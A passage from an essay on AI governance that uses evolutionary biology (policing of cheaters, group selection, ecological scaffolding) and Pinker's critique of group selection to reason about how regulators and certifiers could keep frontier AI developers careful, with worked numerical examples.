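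The contract still needs an enforcer, because a developer that secretly dropped the programme would save 5 and lose only 1. Foresight also helps developers evade enforcement. Insect workers adapt to policing over generations, whereas a company can prepare for a test, or lobby against it, as soon as a regulator announces it. Foresight therefore makes restraint easier to start but not to maintain. Because developers can anticipate penalties, a credible one can also influence them before anyone has to impose it.

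### A few unequal developers

A body has trillions of cells, and no healthy cell is nearly as powerful as the rest combined. The "parliament of genes" likewise depends on most genes being able to switch off a selfish minority. But a leading AI developer might be more powerful than all its rivals combined, and it might also become more powerful than its regulator.

If a developer starts with a tenth of its regulator's resources and doubles them every year, while the regulator's grow by 10 per cent a year, the developer overtakes the regulator in just under four years. Courts and police also back the regulator, so a larger budget would not exempt the developer from the law. But the developer could hire away the regulator's best inspectors, and advanced AI might also give the developer political or military power.

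Having few developers is also an advantage, because a regulator can watch each one closely. However, luck has more influence in a small group. If one of five developers cuts its safety work and succeeds, that is weak evidence that such cuts lead to success, though the others may copy them anyway.

Inequality among developers weakens the parts of the model that rely on equal members or majorities, but it strengthens the case for giving a regulator its powers before any developer is far ahead.

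### Leaving the group

Most cells cannot survive outside their body, but a company can move to another country. If a rule costs a developer $300 million a year and moving costs $1 billion, moving saves money if the developer expects the rule to last more than about three years and four months.

Because AI developers can move between countries, rules need to apply to their sales or chips as well as their offices. This mobility also strengthens the case for agreements between countries. Some freedom to leave is still valuable, since it gives companies and their staff a protection against corrupt or incompetent regulators that cells don't have.

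### Rights and legitimate interests

When a body destroys healthy cells to stop an infection, the loss matters only if it harms the body. Closing a company harms people, because its owners have property rights, its employees need their jobs, and its customers may depend on its products. A rule that tied researchers to one employer might keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it would restrict the right to change jobs for people who had done nothing wrong.

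The success of the higher unit is also a poor moral standard. Pinker (2012) points out in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that if virtue meant sacrifice for one's own group in competition with other groups, fascism would be the most virtuous ideology. A person can be virtuous by helping other individuals, whether or not this strengthens the group. A regulator therefore has to justify a restriction by the harm to people that it prevents, rather than by the success of an industry or a country.

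These interests limit what people may copy from the biological explanation, though they do not affect the explanation itself. Companies need a chance to see the evidence against them and to appeal, and penalties should be proportionate. A completed transition, in which members can no longer live apart from the group, would be a bad goal for companies and especially for people.

### Months instead of generations

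Biological controls evolved by trial and error over many generations. *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2019) reports that even in the *Pseudomonas* experiments, which researchers designed to favour better collectives, the measured improvement came after ten generations of collectives. If a country needs three years to pass, enforce and revise a law, ten rounds would take 30 years. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by more than 95 per cent in a single three-year round.

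The difference in pace weakens any argument that institutions will adapt in time because bodies did. It also strengthens the case for preparing rules early and letting regulators update them without a new law. People can remove a bad rule before it causes a disaster, but only if they notice that it is failing.

### The case against the evolutionary vocabulary

A sceptic could accept all this and conclude that the biology is unnecessary, because economists already study externalities and collective action problems. Externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in a decision. In a collective action problem, each member of a group gains by leaving a shared task to the others.

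In the earlier two-bloc example, a developer that stopped being careful gained 0.3 while each of the other nine in its bloc lost 0.2, for a total external cost of 1.8. Any charge above 0.3 would deter the developer, and a charge of 1.8 would cover all the harm to the others. An economist can reach this answer without mentioning genes or levels of selection.

Pinker's essay supports the sceptic. He accepts that natural selection could act on groups if they made copies of themselves, passed on group traits faithfully apart from blind mutations, and competed to leave more descendant groups. He finds that three features of natural selection are missing when people apply it to human societies:

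- People measure a group's success by its size, wealth or power instead of its number of copies.
- Leaders design changes to meet a need, so the changes are not blind.
- The success belongs to the group itself. The Roman Empire conquered its neighbours, but it did not leave a long line of slightly altered baby empires.

All three points apply to AI developers. Investors value a company's revenue and technology rather than the number of companies descended from it, managers plan the company's strategy, and the company grows. Pinker compares this use of "selection" to explaining the spread of steel-belted tyres by "tire selection", and concludes that the term adds little to what people already call history.

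Some of the best evidence about enforcement also comes from outside evolutionary biology. The pollution-audit trial in Gujarat tested auditors' incentives, and the rule that an expected fine must exceed the gain from a breach is ordinary economics.

In *Too late*, Henrich replied to Pinker that models of cultural evolution and group selection had already proved useful. ProSocial World's *Clash of Paradigms* (2012) attributes some of the wider dispute to misunderstandings between two schools. But a model that helps explain human history may add nothing to AI policy.

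### What the theory adds

Evolutionary theory is useful for examining where suppression acts and who gains from it. A fine takes money from a company after a breach, whereas fair meiosis removes the possible gain in advance and germline sequestration stops a gain from passing to the next generation. This suggests asking whether a penalty also stops a developer that won a lead by cheating from using that lead to train its next model.

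O'Connor describes Godfrey-Smith's related idea that populations can "de-Darwinize". As a body evolves, a cell's success comes to depend mostly on its position instead of its own traits, so selection among cells has less effect. A rule could do this selectively for AI developers, so that skipping tests no longer affected which developer succeeded but making better products still did.

Evolutionary theorists also have to explain why enforcement itself persists, because a trait that only harmed its carriers would disappear. Anyone proposing an AI regulator should likewise explain why its staff, its funders and the governments behind it would keep enforcing the rules. Economists ask this too, so the evolutionary theory's only advantage here is that it emphasizes the question more.

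Pinker's critique also weakens arguments about suppression less than it weakens arguments about self-sacrifice, because a theory of suppression does not need altruistic members. He argues that early states relied on brutal coercion and that armies relied on pay, conscription and the threat of execution. On his account, organised groups beat groups of selfish individuals without their members having evolved to sacrifice themselves.

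The evolutionary vocabulary proves nothing about AI policy. It can help people notice options and failures they might otherwise miss, but they have to test each one with evidence about companies.

### Selection under an imposed structure

Ecological scaffolding, another part of evolutionary theory, fits designed institutions better. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) define an ecological scaffold as an environmental structure that lets groups vary, reproduce and pass on traits before they can do so by themselves. On this view, cooperation can result from selection among groups and doesn't have to exist beforehand.

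Black and colleagues modelled cells that live on separate patches of food. One cell founds each patch, and its descendants multiply until the food runs out, then start to die. At fixed intervals, randomly chosen cells are carried to new patches, for example by wind or water. The more living cells a patch has at that moment, the more new patches it founds. Within a patch, faster-growing mutants always increase their share of the population relative to slower cells.

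Whether faster or slower growth evolved depended on when the cells dispersed. At the starting growth rate, a patch's population peaked at time 16.5. When cells dispersed at time 10, faster growth evolved, up to the maximum the model allowed. When they dispersed at time 30, patches full of fast-growing cells had already run out of food and had few survivors, so slower growth evolved.

In another version, cells could produce sterile cells that used food but helped others to disperse. With the long interval, the chance that a division produced a sterile cell rose from zero to about 8 per cent. When the sterile cells gave no help, selection eliminated them. Founding each patch from a single cell limited conflict within it, so no cell had to recognise its relatives or punish cheats.

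A regulator could similarly change which developers succeed without expecting them to care about one another. Rainey notes that a scaffold changes the conditions of selection but is not itself the unit that evolves. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* discusses building scaffolds deliberately, though for people and AI systems as partners rather than companies.

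### What a scaffold for developers would require

Ball's proposal for competing private certifiers could create selection among groups of developers. Each certifier and the developers it certifies would resemble a patch. If a government commission closed certifiers whose developers had poor safety records and let the others take on new developers, the more careful groups would grow.

The scheme would need several groups that differed from one another. Five frontier developers might form only two or three groups, and luck could then determine which did best. Developers would also have to stay in their group long enough to share its results, just as cells in the model stay in their patch until dispersal. Otherwise, a careless developer could join a careful group, benefit from its reputation and leave before the review.

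The timing of reviews would matter as much as it does for the cells. Suppose a careless group doubles its revenue every year for two years, then loses 90 per cent of it after an accident in the third, while a careful group grows by 20 per cent a year. After two years, the careless group has four times its original revenue and the careful group has 44 per cent more than it started with. After three, the careless group has only 40 per cent of its original revenue, while the careful group has 73 per cent more. Rewarding groups for their growth over the first two years would favour carelessness.

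In the model, a failed patch of food harms nobody outside it, and no supervisor has to judge the patches. A failed group of AI developers might harm outsiders, so the commission could not wait for disasters to reveal which groups were careless. It would have to judge them by warning signs such as near misses and failed surprise tests, which developers might learn to hide.

### Whether restraint would last without the scaffold

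If the patches disappeared from Black and colleagues' basic model, selection among groups would end at once. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) examined when a trait can outlast the conditions that produced it. They kept the patches but returned the conditions to their original settings, so their model is closer to relaxing a rule than to abolishing it.

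The study found three requirements for a new behaviour to last after the scaffold is removed. Both the old behaviour and the new one must be stable under the original conditions. The old one must be unstable under the scaffold. The scaffold must also last long enough for the population to get close to the new behaviour, so that selection carries it the rest of the way once the original conditions return. The trait reverted when each cell had a fixed tendency to divide or leave its patch, but it could last when that tendency depended on the number of neighbours.

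A temporary rule for AI developers could work in the same way if being careful became worthwhile once enough companies did it. Suppose an audit costs 4 units, and a developer without one loses 1 unit for each audited rival because customers come to expect audits. If none of ten developers has an audit, the first to buy one loses 4. If a temporary rule gets six to buy audits, each of them has five audited rivals, so stopping would lose it 5 and save only 4. The other four would each lose 6 without an audit, so they would buy one too. The government could then end the requirement, and all ten would continue buying audits.

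If the rule covered only three developers, each would save 4 and lose 2 by stopping its audits, so the audits would end when the rule did. The same would happen with any number of developers if customers ignored the audits, so the government would have to keep the rule in place.

Doulcier and colleagues also suggest that new kinds of group may arise only in rare "Goldilocks zones" and then spread to places where they could not have started. A country with attentive customers and a capable regulator might similarly be the first to establish audits. Other countries could adopt them later, once more developers had the staff and methods to carry them out.
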